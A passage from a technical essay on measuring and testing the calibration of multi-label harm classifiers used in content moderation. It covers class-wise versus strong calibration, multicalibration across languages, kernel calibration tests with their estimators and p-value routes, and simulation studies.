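which is also the definition that Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, adopt for multi-label text classifiers. Strong calibration, for a classifier with 13 categories like OpenAI's, becomes

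P(Y_c = 1 | s_1, …, s_13) = s_c

for every category c. This is a claim about each label separately, given all the scores. A still more demanding standard is calibration of the joint distribution, which covers the probability of every possible combination of labels. With 13 yes-or-no categories there are 2^13, or 8,192, combinations. Thirteen scores do not contain that many probabilities, so a classifier that returns only category scores makes no joint forecast at all, unless someone adds an assumption about how the categories go together.

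A small example shows what class-wise calibration can hide. Categories A and B each get a score of 0.2 or 0.8, and the four combinations are equally common:

| Score for A | Score for B | True rate of A | True rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Items with an A score of 0.2 have true rates of 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The true rates for items with an A score of 0.8 average 0.8. The same is true of B, so each category has a perfect reliability diagram and an ECE of 0. But in all four combinations of A and B scores, both scores are wrong by 0.1.

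This pattern could arise if two harms tend to occur together and the classifier's scores do not reflect this. Recalibrating one category at a time would not help. Isotonic regression on A uses only A's scores, which already match A's frequencies, so it changes nothing. The correction has to use both scores, adding 0.1 to each when the other is 0.8 and subtracting 0.1 when the other is 0.2.

### Which kind a decision needs

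Class-wise calibration is enough if each category has its own threshold and action. For example, a platform might show a helpline number when the self-harm score is high and remove a post when the hate score is high. Elkan's cost rule then applies to each category separately. The rule's probability p is correct on average for items with a given score, and no other cutoff on that score would give a lower expected loss. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) reports a related result for Hamming loss, the share of category decisions that are wrong. Minimising it requires only a good probability and a threshold for each category, whether or not the categories are independent.

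Deciding from A's score alone may still not be optimal, because the other scores may carry information about A. In the example, suppose that missing an A is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 0.25. Items with an A score of 0.2 pass, which is right for the group as a whole, since the expected loss per item is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for passing and 0.8 for blocking. But among those that also have a B score of 0.8, the true rate of A is 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.9 for passing and 0.7 for blocking. An operator who looks only at A's score can't make this improvement, but can still estimate the average loss correctly.

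An operator whose action depends on several scores needs strong calibration. Suppose a platform publishes posts without human review when the scores for A and B are both 0.2. The scores imply 40 violations per 100 such posts, counting A and B separately, but the true number is 20. If the platform escalates posts when both scores are 0.8, the scores imply 160 violations per 100 posts, but the true number is 180. Class-wise checks would not detect either error.

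Even strong calibration doesn't determine the chance that an item violates at least one rule, which operators often want to know because they block whole items. Suppose two categories both have a score of 0.2, and both scores are right given everything else the classifier returned. If the two harms always occur together, the chance of at least one is 0.2. If they are independent, it is 0.36, and if they never occur together, it is 0.4. ShieldGemma's overall score, the highest of its category scores, would be 0.2 in all three cases. With 13 categories at 0.05 each, the chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65. The easiest solution is probably to calibrate a separate score for "any harm", which needs only one yes-or-no label per item.

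Decisions that depend on the exact combination of harm categories require at least part of the categories' joint distribution. According to *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers*, a classifier has the best chance of getting every label right if it predicts the most probable combination, which can differ from the set it would get by thresholding each category's probability separately.

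A common shortcut is to multiply the separate probabilities as if the categories were independent, but this can assign probability to combinations that the category definitions rule out. The film frame in OpenAI's guide scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, so multiplying gives a probability of 0.05 that the frame is graphically violent but not violent. Henning and colleagues add that with many labels the products become too small to evaluate, and that counting only exact matches treats a near miss as a complete failure.

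### A subset that scores higher than the whole

In the same sample response, the frame scores 0.0022 for harassment/threatening and 0.0012 for harassment. These scores cannot both be right. OpenAI defines harassment/threatening as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm towards a target, so harassment must be at least as probable.

If this pair of scores recurs, the classifier can't be strongly calibrated. Among items with the same full set of scores, threatening harassment cannot be more common than harassment, so at least one of the two numbers has to be wrong. The pair is still compatible with class-wise calibration. Consider two equally large groups of texts, with larger numbers for clarity:

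| Group | Harassment score | True rate | Threatening score | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The score of 0.3 for the threatening category is right on average over the two groups, and both harassment scores are right. Each category would therefore pass a class-wise check, even though the scores in group 1 contradict the definitions.

For OpenAI's current model, this is an inference from one sample with tiny values. The difference is 0.001, too small to change any likely decision. The input was also a single image, and the guide lists both categories as text-only and says such categories score 0 when the input is only an image. The small numbers may therefore be residual values not meant to be interpreted. The other parent and child categories in the sample are in the right order, as are those in *Create moderation*, where harassment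 scores 0.82 and harassment/threatening 0.80.

An older model gives a larger reversal. In a third-party copy of OpenAI's *Moderations*, an earlier API reference, a short text threat scores higher for harassment/threatening (0.57) than for harassment (0.52). Both values are close to where an operator might put a threshold. This single example from an unofficial copy does not show how often the current model reverses the order.

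Anyone with access to the service could easily check this by running a large sample of texts through it and counting the reversed pairs, which requires no reviewers' labels. The obvious repair is to lower the subcategory's score to that of its parent, but this can raise the class-wise ECE even when it improves the scores. In the two groups above, it would correct the threatening score in group 1 from 0.3 to 0.2. Only group 2, where the true rate is 0.4, would then have a score of 0.3. The category's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.05 because group 1 would no longer cancel the error in group 2.

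### Measuring one category at a time

Even class-wise calibration is easy to measure wrongly. Henning and colleagues criticise earlier work on multi-label calibration for putting the scores of all labels into one set of bins. Suppose 100 texts have a hate score of 0.2 and 30 of them are hateful, while 100 texts have a self-harm score of 0.2 and 10 of them are about self-harm. When the scores are pooled, the label applies in 40 of 200 cases, or 20%, so the ECE is 0 even though each category is off by 0.1. Computing an ECE for each category and then averaging avoids this cancellation, but the average can still hide a badly calibrated category. If one of 13 categories has an ECE of 0.13 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.01.

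When labels rarely apply, most equal-width bins are nearly empty, and equal-mass bins mix high scores with low ones, so Henning and colleagues also propose a new way of binning. Their method, ECE_ML, separates scores of 0.5 and above from lower ones, then forms equal-mass bins within each part, by default five on each side with at least five items per bin. It averages the gaps across bins without weighting them by the number of items. They tested it on about 800,000 news articles with 103 topics and about 53,000 medical notes with 8,930 codes.

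This change clearly reveals only one of the two faults in the earlier rare-harm example, where both classifiers had an ECE of 0.009. The classifier whose scores of 0.60 were far too high gets an ECE_ML of 0.22. The classifier that gave 0.001 to items with a true rate of 0.01 gets about 0.0045, so it looks better, because splitting at 0.5 gives half the weight to its accurate high scores and the gap among its low scores is still tiny in absolute terms.

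Henning and colleagues allow a different split when an operator has chosen another threshold, for instance for safety reasons. Splitting at 0.005 would give the same result here, because no score lies between 0.005 and 0.5. A team that cares about very low probabilities would still need the ratio of expected to observed harmful items.

### Calibration within groups

A classifier can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for particular languages, regions or products. Suppose 10,000 texts have hate scores very close to 0.10, and 1,000 of them are hateful. The hateful texts include 800 of the 9,000 in English (8.9%) and 200 of the 1,000 in Bengali (20%). Strong calibration doesn't rule out this error, because the text's language is not one of the scores.

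Multicalibration requires the scores to be right within every one of a list of groups:

P(Y_c = 1 | s_c = p, group g) = p

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the term "multicalibration" in 2018. In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), Guy, Haimovich and colleagues propose a way to measure multicalibration with one number. For each group, they sort the n items by score and keep a running total of label minus score, divided by n. The Kuiper statistic D is the difference between the highest and lowest points of this running total, counting its start at 0. It equals the largest total error over any range of scores, so calculating it doesn't require bins.

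A small group can have a large D by chance. Guy and colleagues therefore compare it with the noise that a calibrated classifier would produce:

σ = √(Σ s(1 − s)) / n

The metric is the largest value of D_g × σ_all / σ_g over all groups g, including the full population. Multiplying by σ_all keeps the full population's value on its original scale from 0 to 1.

In the language example, D is about 0.10 for the Bengali texts and σ is 0.0095, so the error is more than ten times the noise. For the English texts, D is about 0.011, or 3.5 times the noise. The metric selects the Bengali texts and equals about 0.03. With only 50 Bengali texts and the same 20% rate of hate, D would be about 2.4 times the noise, not far above the average of up to 1.6 that calibrated scores produce by chance.

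With this weighting, those 50 texts would contribute only about 0.007 to the metric, even though speakers of Bengali would face the same error as before. A moderation team should therefore publish the raw gap and the number of items for each language alongside the metric. Guy and colleagues designed the weighting to stop small groups from making the results noisy, and in their experiments the metric did become noisy without it. They tested it on data from a US census survey and the 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, but not on harm classifiers.

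The groups can come from a list, or from an algorithm that Guy and colleagues provide, which repeatedly picks a variable at random and splits the data at its median. An analyst can use another category's score as the variable. In the example with categories A and B, the items with a B score of 0.8 form a group in which A's score is always 0.1 too low. Measuring A's calibration over groups formed by B's score would reveal this error, which A's own reliability diagram does not show.

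Grouping items by score range works well for two categories. With 13, splitting each score into just two ranges produces up to 8,192 groups, most of them with few or no items. Kernel tests avoid this grouping by comparing pairs of items with similar scores across all categories.

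## How a kernel test checks the whole set of probabilities

The kernel test that Widmann and colleagues proposed in 2019 starts from residuals, where a residual is the outcome minus the prediction. Suppose the earlier guard, which sorts texts into "safe", "hate" and "self-harm", gives a text the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and reviewers decide that the text is hate. The outcome has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others, so it is (0, 1, 0), and the residual is (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1).

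A single residual is weak evidence of miscalibration, because 20% of texts with this prediction should be hate even if the classifier is calibrated. Strong calibration requires the residuals to average zero over all texts with the same prediction, so the prediction alone shouldn't indicate whether they tend to be positive or negative. The test checks whether any smooth function of the prediction can predict this tendency.

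### From residuals to one number

It helps to imagine a bettor who sees only the guard's probabilities and can buy or sell bets at those prices. A bet on hate costs 0.2 when the guard gives hate a probability of 0.2, and it pays 1 if the text is hate. The bettor follows a rule f, which turns each prediction into a number of bets on each class (a negative number means selling). The average profit is

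E[(e_Y − g(X))ᵀ f(g(X))]

Here X is the text, Y is its correct class, g(X) is the list of predicted probabilities, and e_Y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists class by class and adding up the results. If the guard is strongly calibrated, every rule has an average profit of zero. If it isn't, some rule has a positive average profit, for example by betting on hate wherever hate is more common than the guard predicts.

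The largest possible profit is a natural measure of miscalibration if the betting rules are limited. Without a limit, a bettor with a winning rule can always double the stakes, so the largest profit over all continuous rules is either zero or infinite, as Widmann and colleagues note. Different limits give different measures. Suppose the stake on each class can be at most 1 in either direction but can change abruptly from one prediction to the next. The best rule then bets 1 in the direction of every gap, and its profit is the true expected calibration error (ECE), summed over the classes.

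The kernel test limits the bettor to smooth rules. A kernel k(s, s′) measures how similar two predictions are. For example, exp(−distance/0.5) is 1 for identical predictions and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Holding s′ fixed gives a bump centred at s′, and the bettor may use any rule that is a sum of multiples of these bumps. These rules belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each rule has a norm, which grows with the size of the stakes and with how abruptly they change. The kernel calibration error (KCE) is the largest average profit among rules with a norm of at most 1.

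The best rule has a simple form. At a prediction t, its stakes are proportional to

μ(t) = E[k(g(X), t) (e_Y − g(X))]

This is the average of all residuals, with more weight on those whose predictions are close to t. The average profit of any rule f equals the inner product of f and μ, so the largest profit is the norm of μ. Squaring that norm multiplies an average by itself, and a product of two averages is an average over pairs of independent items. The result is the squared kernel calibration error:

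SKCE = E[(e_Y − g(X))ᵀ k(g(X), g(X′)) (e_Y′ − g(X′))]

where X′ and Y′ are a second text and its class, drawn independently of the first. In general k returns a matrix, so the hate residual of one text can also multiply the self-harm residual of another. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) writes out this general version as a sum over pairs of items and pairs of classes. In their experiments Widmann and colleagues used one number times the identity matrix, which multiplies residuals only within the same class.

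### One pair by hand

Suppose the guard gives a second text the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and it is also hate. Its residual is (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1). Multiplying the two residuals class by class gives

0.42 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.99

The straight-line distance between the two predictions is 0.14, so the kernel exp(−distance/0.5) is 0.75, and the pair contributes about +0.75. If the second text is safe instead, its residual is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). The products then add up to −0.51, and the pair contributes about −0.38. (Widmann and colleagues measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences, which would give +0.81 and −0.42.)

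A contribution is positive when the guard makes similar errors on two similar predictions, as it did here by giving hate too little probability both times. It is negative when the errors go in opposite directions. Both can happen by chance, but for a calibrated guard they average out to zero. For example, if the second prediction is right, the second text is safe with probability 0.6, hate with 0.3 and self-harm with 0.1. The corresponding contributions are −0.38, +0.75 and +0.07, and their probability-weighted average is zero.

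Now suppose that the true frequencies for both predictions are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The gaps are (−0.2, 0.2, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0), and the average contribution is 0.04 × 0.75, or 0.03. Individual pairs still contribute anything from −0.38 to +0.97, so the test has to average a great many of them.

### Why it needs no bins

SKCE can be computed from scores and labels alone, whereas ECE also requires the true frequency of harm at each score, which analysts have to estimate, usually with bins. Once the predictions for two separate items are fixed, their residuals are independent, so the average of the residuals' product is the product of the two true gaps. Chatterjee and Barber's estimator for a single score uses the same fact when it multiplies the residuals of neighbouring items. Sets of several scores have no natural order, so the kernel test uses all pairs of items and gives more weight to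 pairs with similar scores.

Whether an SKCE of zero guarantees strong calibration depends on the kernel. A constant kernel allows only rules that place the same bets on every text, so SKCE is zero whenever each class's average probability equals its base rate, which is a very weak property. A kernel is universal if its rules can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely. The Gaussian kernel and the exponential kernel above are both universal.

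With a universal kernel, SKCE is zero only if the guard is strongly calibrated. The proof goes roughly as follows. If the guard is not strongly calibrated, there is a set of predictions, occurring with positive probability, on which some bet has a positive expected profit, so a rule that places this bet only on that set makes a profit on average. The rule's stakes jump at the edge of the set, but a continuous rule can approximate it closely enough to keep most of the profit, and one of the kernel's own rules can approximate the continuous rule closely enough to stay profitable. Scaling that rule's norm down to 1 shrinks the profit but keeps it above zero, so SKCE is positive.

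### The version for a single score

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain had already introduced a kernel measure for one probability in 2018, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). With the label Y equal to 1 or 0 and the score s, its square is

MMCE² = E[(Y − s)(Y′ − s′) k(s, s′)]

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), which builds a training objective on MMCE, also notes that with a universal kernel, MMCE is zero only for calibrated scores. Widmann and colleagues show that MMCE is a special case of KCE. They reduce each prediction to two numbers, the top label's probability and one minus that probability, and each outcome to "right" or "wrong". The two residuals are then equal and opposite, so every product of residuals counts twice, and halving the kernel corrects for this.

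Used this way, MMCE tests only top-label calibration, which has the gaps described earlier. But the formula works just as well with a harm category's own label and score, in which case it tests class-wise calibration.

MMCE also changes much less than ECE when Classifier B's scores of 0.10 move to 0.099 or 0.101. The true ECE rises from 0 to 0.179, but MMCE, with the kernel exp(−distance/0.5), rises to only 0.008. To use the difference between 0.099 and 0.101, a rule would have to reverse its bets within 0.002, which would give it a very large norm.

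### Scores that do not add up to one

Widmann and colleagues assume that each item has exactly one correct class, while harm categories overlap. The following adaptation is a derivation from general theorems rather than a published test of harm classifiers. Let Y be the list of an item's labels, with a 1 for every category that applies, and let s be its list of scores. The residual is Y − s, and the statistic becomes

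SKCE = E[k(s, s′) Σ_c (Y_c − s_c)(Y′_c − s′_c)]

The betting argument requires only that, under the null hypothesis, the residuals average zero given the prediction, so it also works when the probabilities don't add up to one. For multi-label scores, this condition is the same as strong calibration, meaning that each category's probability is correct given all the scores.

Econometricians call such a condition a conditional moment restriction, and they have tested it with the same statistic. *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction* (Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler, 2020) derives the statistic for residuals of any finite length. *Kernel Minimum Distance Estimation and Testing with Conditional Moment Restrictions* (Li, Lu and Song, 2026) proves that, for kernels including the Gaussian and the exponential, the statistic is zero if and only if every residual has a conditional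 average of zero. The proof doesn't require the scores to be continuously distributed, which matters because many guards give thousands of items exactly the same score.

In the earlier example with categories A and B, the adaptation detects miscalibration that MMCE misses. Each category had a perfect reliability diagram, but its scores were 0.1 too low where the other category scored 0.8 and 0.1 too high where the other scored 0.2. MMCE is zero for both categories because the residuals cancel at each value of the category's own score. The multi-label SKCE, with the kernel exp(−distance/0.5) on both scores together, is 0.0041. On average, pairs of items with the same two scores increase it. Pairs that differ in both scores reduce it, but by less, because they are 0.85 apart and get a weight of only 0.18.

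### Harms that occur together

The statistic does not measure how labels combine within an item, because it multiplies residuals from different items, such as the hate residuals of two items, and never two residuals from the same item. Suppose again that two categories both have a correct score of 0.2, this time on every item. Their harms might always occur together, be independent or never occur together, but the average residual and the statistic are zero in all three cases. A matrix kernel that mixed the categories would not change this, because it would still multiply residuals from separate items.

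*Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) provides a framework that can test the combinations, since it covers any kind of outcome, including real numbers and graphs. It compares two collections of pairs. One matches each prediction with its actual outcome, and the other matches it with an outcome drawn at random from the predicted distribution. The model is calibrated exactly when both collections come from the same distribution. The kernel now measures the similarity of two prediction–outcome pairs, usually by multiplying a kernel for predictions by a kernel for outcomes.

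The outcome kernel determines which errors the test can detect. If it is 1 for equal classes and 0 for different ones, the result is the 2019 test. *h-calibration* (2025) shows that, in general, each entry of the 2019 test's matrix is the outcome kernel's value for one pair of classes.

For overlapping harms, the outcome kernel could count the labels that two items share. This gives the multi-label SKCE above, which misses dependence between harms. Another choice is exp(−number of categories in which the two label sets differ), which can distinguish any two distributions over label sets. In the example with two scores of 0.2, if the simulated labels are independent, this kernel gives 0.041 when the harms always occur together and 0.003 when they never do.

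That proviso is hard to meet, because simulating label sets requires the probability of every combination, which category scores do not supply. If the analyst assumes independence, the null hypothesis becomes that the scores are right and the harms are independent given the scores. A rejection could then mean that either part is false, and few people would expect harassment and threats to be independent. The simulated averages can also be hard to compute for complex forecasts, a problem that *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) addresses with a later variant of the test.

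### Three ways to average the pairs

In practice an analyst has n labelled items and averages the contributions of pairs. Widmann and colleagues give three estimators:

| Estimator | Pairs in the average | Pairs for 10,000 items | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Every item with every item, itself included | 100,000,000 | n² |
| Unbiased quadratic | Every two different items | 49,995,000 | n² |
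| Unbiased linear | First with second, third with fourth, and so on | 5,000 | n |

The first estimator is too high on average because an item paired with itself always contributes a positive amount. In the example with A and B, these self-pairs add about 0.0003 for 1,000 items. The other two estimators are right on average, and they can be slightly negative when the scores are well calibrated.

Near-copies of the same text bias all three in a similar way. Two copies have the same scores and normally the same labels, so they act like an item paired with itself. All the theory assumes independent items, so a team that tests on prompts generated from a few templates should first remove near-duplicates or keep one prompt per template.

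The linear estimator is fast but leaves most of the information unused. The 2022 paper by Widmann and colleagues offers a compromise that splits the data into blocks and uses all pairs within each block. With 100 blocks of 100 items, that is 495,000 pairs. For most moderation teams, though, the computing time hardly matters. The quadratic estimator took around 0.1 seconds for 1,000 items with 1,000 classes on an ordinary computer in 2019, so 10,000 items should take about ten seconds, far less time than labelling them. Lane adds that the linear estimator gets worse somewhere between 100 and 1,000 classes, which is well above the number of categories in any guard described so far.

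### Three routes to a p-value

The estimate has to be compared with what chance would produce for a calibrated classifier. The most cautious route uses distribution-free bounds, which hold for every sample size, every classifier and every distribution of data. For either unbiased estimator and an observed value t above zero, the bound is

p ≤ exp(−⌊n/2⌋ t² / (2B²))

where ⌊n/2⌋ is half the number of items, rounded down, and B is the largest contribution that any pair could make. With a kernel that never exceeds 1, B is 2 for a classifier that picks one class. In the multi-label version it is the number of categories, so the bound gets looser as categories are added. The biased estimator has its own bound, which is often much tighter.

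The second route is a normal approximation for the linear estimator. The estimator's pairs don't overlap, so their contributions are independent, and their average is approximately normal in large samples. The analyst divides the estimate by its standard error and looks up the p-value in a table of the normal distribution.

The quadratic estimator needs a third way to compute a p-value, because each item appears in many pairs. Under the null hypothesis, n times the estimate approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, and the weights depend on the unknown distribution of scores and labels. Analysts usually approximate this sum with a bootstrap. They draw n items from the sample with replacement and recompute the statistic after subtracting each item's average contribution, so that the new values centre on zero even if the classifier is miscalibrated. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions,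 the p-value is the share of new values at least as large as the original.

The bootstrap has another advantage when harms overlap, because it redraws whole items with all their labels and so preserves any dependence between labels. An older method, consistency resampling, draws new labels from the classifier's own probabilities, so it would again require the probability of every combination of labels.

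The choice of route matters enormously. For 1,000 items in the example with A and B, where the true SKCE is 0.0041, these are the estimates that would lead to rejection at the 0.05 level (the last two assume that the labels are independent given the scores):

| Estimator | Route | Estimate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Either unbiased one | Distribution-free bound | 0.22 |
| Biased | Distribution-free bound | 0.024 |
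| Unbiased linear | Normal approximation | 0.01 |
| Unbiased quadratic | Bootstrap | 0.0003 |

Only the bootstrap would reliably detect the error. The biased estimator would need about 5,700 items to exceed the distribution-free cutoff in a typical sample, and the unbiased estimators would need about 2.9 million.

P-values for real classifiers show the same spread. Widmann and colleagues tested several neural networks that sort small photographs into 10 classes, using 10,000 test images. The bootstrap gave a p-value of zero for every network. The normal approximation gave values from about 0.18 to 0.91, and most of the distribution-free bounds were between 0.99 and 1. A report that a guard "passed a kernel calibration test" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it includes the estimator and the method used to get the p-value. Simulations can measure how often each version wrongly rejects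 a calibrated classifier.

All three routes assume that nobody adjusted the scores on the test data. Muandet and colleagues state this assumption. If a team fits a temperature on the same items it tests on, the residuals will be smaller than on new traffic. Li and colleagues derive a correction for parameters chosen by minimising the test statistic itself, but keeping separate test data is simpler.

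### Choosing the kernel

With the kernel exp(−distance/ν), the bandwidth ν determines which items count as similar. The choice of ν matters on a finite sample, although in theory it does not, because any positive ν gives a universal kernel. A very large ν gives all pairs nearly the same weight, so the test mostly checks average scores against base rates, while a very small ν gives hardly any pairs much weight.

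Widmann and colleagues use the median heuristic, which sets ν to the median distance between pairs of predictions from either the test data or a separate data set. They leave the effect of the kernel on the test to future research.

The heuristic works poorly for rare harms. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, 9,800 had a score of 0.001 and 200 had a score of 0.60. About 96% of pairs consist of two items with identical scores, so the median distance is zero and the kernel is undefined. If the scores varied slightly more, the median would be positive but tiny. With a median of 0.002, two items with scores of 0.30 and 0.35 would get a weight of exp(−25), which is practically zero, so the test would compare high scores only with near-identical ones. One remedy is to take the median only over items with at least one score above a threshold such as 0.05.

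Another option is to measure the distance between log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), instead of scores. On that scale 0.001 and 0.01 are 2.3 apart, while 0.60 and 0.61 are 0.04 apart. The 2022 paper shows that kernels on transformed predictions remain universal if the transformation is continuous and never maps two predictions to the same point. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so they would need a small adjustment first.

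The test can also weight the categories differently. Suppose a common category has a score of 0.5 on all 1,000 items and is perfectly calibrated, while a rare one has a score of 0.001 on every item but a true rate of 0.01. According to its scores, the rare category should have 1 harmful item, but it has about 10. Tested alone, it would clearly fail. In the combined statistic it contributes only 0.00008, while chance variation in the common category has a standard deviation of about 0.00035, so the combined test will almost certainly miss the rare category's miscalibration.

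The team can correct this by multiplying each category's products by a weight, such as 1 divided by the average of s(1 − s) for that category. The kernel stays universal if every weight is positive, by a theorem that Widmann and colleagues cite. The team should set the weights before it looks at the labels, because otherwise the p-value is not valid.

### After a rejection

A small p-value is evidence that at least one category's scores are wrong for some combinations of scores. It does not identify the category. It also does not show whether the scores are too high or too low, because the SKCE uses products of residuals, and two negative residuals give the same product as two positive ones of the same size. In the rare-harm example, one classifier missed nearly half of the harmful items and the other raised many false alarms, yet both have an SKCE of about 0.00008.

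The p-value does not measure the size of the error either, because with enough data the test will reject a classifier whose scores are off by a trivial amount. SKCE itself is little help in judging size, because calibration errors lack a meaningful unit, as Widmann and colleagues point out, and their estimators ranked the photograph networks in different orders.

With a kernel that treats the categories separately, SKCE is a sum with one term per category, so each term can be tested separately. The similarity still depends on all the scores, so a category can fail its test even if its own reliability diagram is perfect. Thirteen tests at the 0.05 level would produce a false alarm fairly often, and Holm's correction prevents this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output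 Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) applies the same correction to a large set of calibration tests for models that forecast several numbers at once.

The function μ from the derivation shows the direction of the error, and Muandet and colleagues suggest inspecting it to see where the violation lies. For category A at a given set of scores, an analyst multiplies each item's A residual by its similarity weight, averages the products, and divides by the average weight. A positive result means that A's scores are too low there. In the example, the result is +0.046 where A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.8, and −0.046 where both score 0.2. The sign is right, but the size is less than half of the true 0.1 because a bandwidth of 0.5 blends in items with other scores. Reducing the bandwidth to 0.1 makes the size almost exactly right. *Local Calibration* (2021) develops a related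 kernel measure of the error around a single prediction, because measures like ECE give only an aggregate over the whole data set.

Plain counts are the easiest measure of the error's size to act on. In the example, 250 of the 1,000 items score 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. These scores predict 50 cases of A among the 250 items, but reviewers would find about 75. The analyst should use one half of the data to find such a region of scores and the other half to count the cases, because part of the gap in any sample's worst-looking region is due to chance.

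## Simulations where the true probabilities are known

The true probabilities are unknown for a real guard, so nobody can check whether a calibration test was right to reject its scores. In a simulation, researchers choose the true probabilities and draw the labels from them. If the scores equal those probabilities, every rejection is false, and a test at the 0.05 level should reject in about 5% of data sets. If the researchers build an error into the scores, the share of data sets in which the test rejects is its power to detect that error. Calibration tests use only scores and labels, so these simulations need no texts or reviewers.

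### The 2019 experiment

Widmann and colleagues simulated data sets of 250 labelled predictions for 10 classes. They drew the predictions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to 1, with settings that imitate a trained network. In about 77% of the predictions, one class has more than half of the probability. Three generators then supplied the labels:

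| Generator | How it picks each label | True ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | From the predicted probabilities | 0 |
| Overwritten | From the predicted probabilities half of the time, otherwise always class 1 | 0.45 |
| Random | Every class with probability 0.1, whatever the prediction | 0.71 |

ECE here is half the sum of the gaps over all classes, so it covers the whole prediction. Widmann and colleagues drew 10,000 data sets from each generator and ran the kernel tests on all of them. They also ran an older test that compares the binned ECE with values from consistency resampling.

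The distribution-free bounds had little power. By the formula for the unbiased estimators, the bound with 250 items falls to 0.05 only if the estimate reaches 0.44, but the true SKCE of the overwritten generator is at most 0.225 at any bandwidth, even though half of its labels do not depend on the prediction.

The normal approximation and the bootstrap both had error rates close to the nominal rate on the calibrated generator. The bootstrap with the quadratic estimator also rejected the two miscalibrated generators very reliably, while the linear estimator rejected them less often.

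The ECE test rejected the calibrated generator too often. Widmann and colleagues trace this to p-values that are too small on average. This is probably because consistency resampling redraws the predictions with replacement before it draws new labels. Some predictions then appear several times, so their bins contain more items and have smaller chance gaps than the bins in the original data, which makes the original ECE look large by comparison.

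These results are good evidence that the bootstrap version works as intended, but weak evidence about its power, because the built-in errors are very large. An operator could probably notice an ECE of 0.45 without a test. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) uses smaller errors, again with 10 classes. Its likelihood-ratio test compares the original predictions with a version corrected by a shift and a scale on the log-odds. The largest simulated shift multiplies one category's odds by 1.4, which turns a probability of 0.10 into about 0.135. Power increased with the size of the shift and with the sample size, which ranged from 400 to 5,000 items. The test is designed to detect errors that a shift and a scale can correct, so it may miss others.

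Small errors can be hard to detect even in very large samples. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) simulated estimates of averages instead of class probabilities, with 1,000 samples for each setting. A likelihood-ratio test reliably detected a large error with more than 10,000 observations, but detected a small one only about 60% of the time with 50,000.

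### What more classes do to the tests

Widmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with other numbers of classes, up to 1,000, still with 250 predictions. As they added classes, the bias of the binned ECE grew, and the ECE was high even for calibrated generators. The p-values from the ECE test also became less reliable, but they worsened less when the bins adapted to the data.

Binning fails here because there are far too many bins. *T-Cal* (2022), a paper on another binned test, divides the predictions for K classes into m^(K−1) cells. With 10 classes and m = 3, that is 19,683 cells for 250 items. An item alone in its cell contributes a gap of 1 minus the predicted probability of its label, however good the classifier is. If every item were alone, the calibrated generator would have an average ECE of 0.45, the same as the true ECE of the overwritten generator. With 100 classes and the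 same Dirichlet settings, that average would be 0.90.

The kernel estimators did not have this problem, but in some runs with 100 and 1,000 classes the linear estimator's values fell into several separate clusters. The linear estimator uses only 125 pairs of items. With so many classes, few pairs have matching labels, and each match makes the estimate jump, which probably explains the clusters. A normal approximation fits such a distribution badly. Current guards have far fewer categories, but rare harms can produce the same pattern because a pair will almost never contain two items with the same rare label.

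### Comparing real labels with simulated ones

The quadratic estimator's test is slow because it uses the bootstrap. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2024) avoids the bootstrap by using a statistic that is approximately normal when the classifier is calibrated, so the statistic only has to be computed once.

The method draws a simulated label for each item from the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier is calibrated, real and simulated labels have the same distribution among items with the same prediction. For yes-or-no labels and the simplest kernel, the method subtracts each item's real label from its simulated one. It then multiplies this difference by the same difference for each of the item's nearest neighbours (the items with the most similar predictions) and averages the products. The calculation is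 close to SKCE, but it uses a simulated label instead of the predicted probability and pairs each item only with its nearest neighbours.

Their simulation had two classes and 100 items per data set, with 500 data sets for each setting. These are the shares of calibrated data sets that each test rejected at the 0.05 level, using 15 neighbours:

| Average score | SKCE with bootstrap | Neighbours, one simulated label | Neighbours, 20 simulated labels |
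|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 7.6% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.4 | 7.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 5.2% | 4.4% |

With 500 data sets, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the excess for SKCE is small but probably real. In the miscalibrated version, the true rate for a score s was s − s², so scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both had a true rate of 0.09. SKCE had slightly more power than the new test, which makes sense because the new test's simulated labels add noise. Using more neighbours, or 20 simulated labels per item, narrowed the difference. The new test was also much faster than SKCE.

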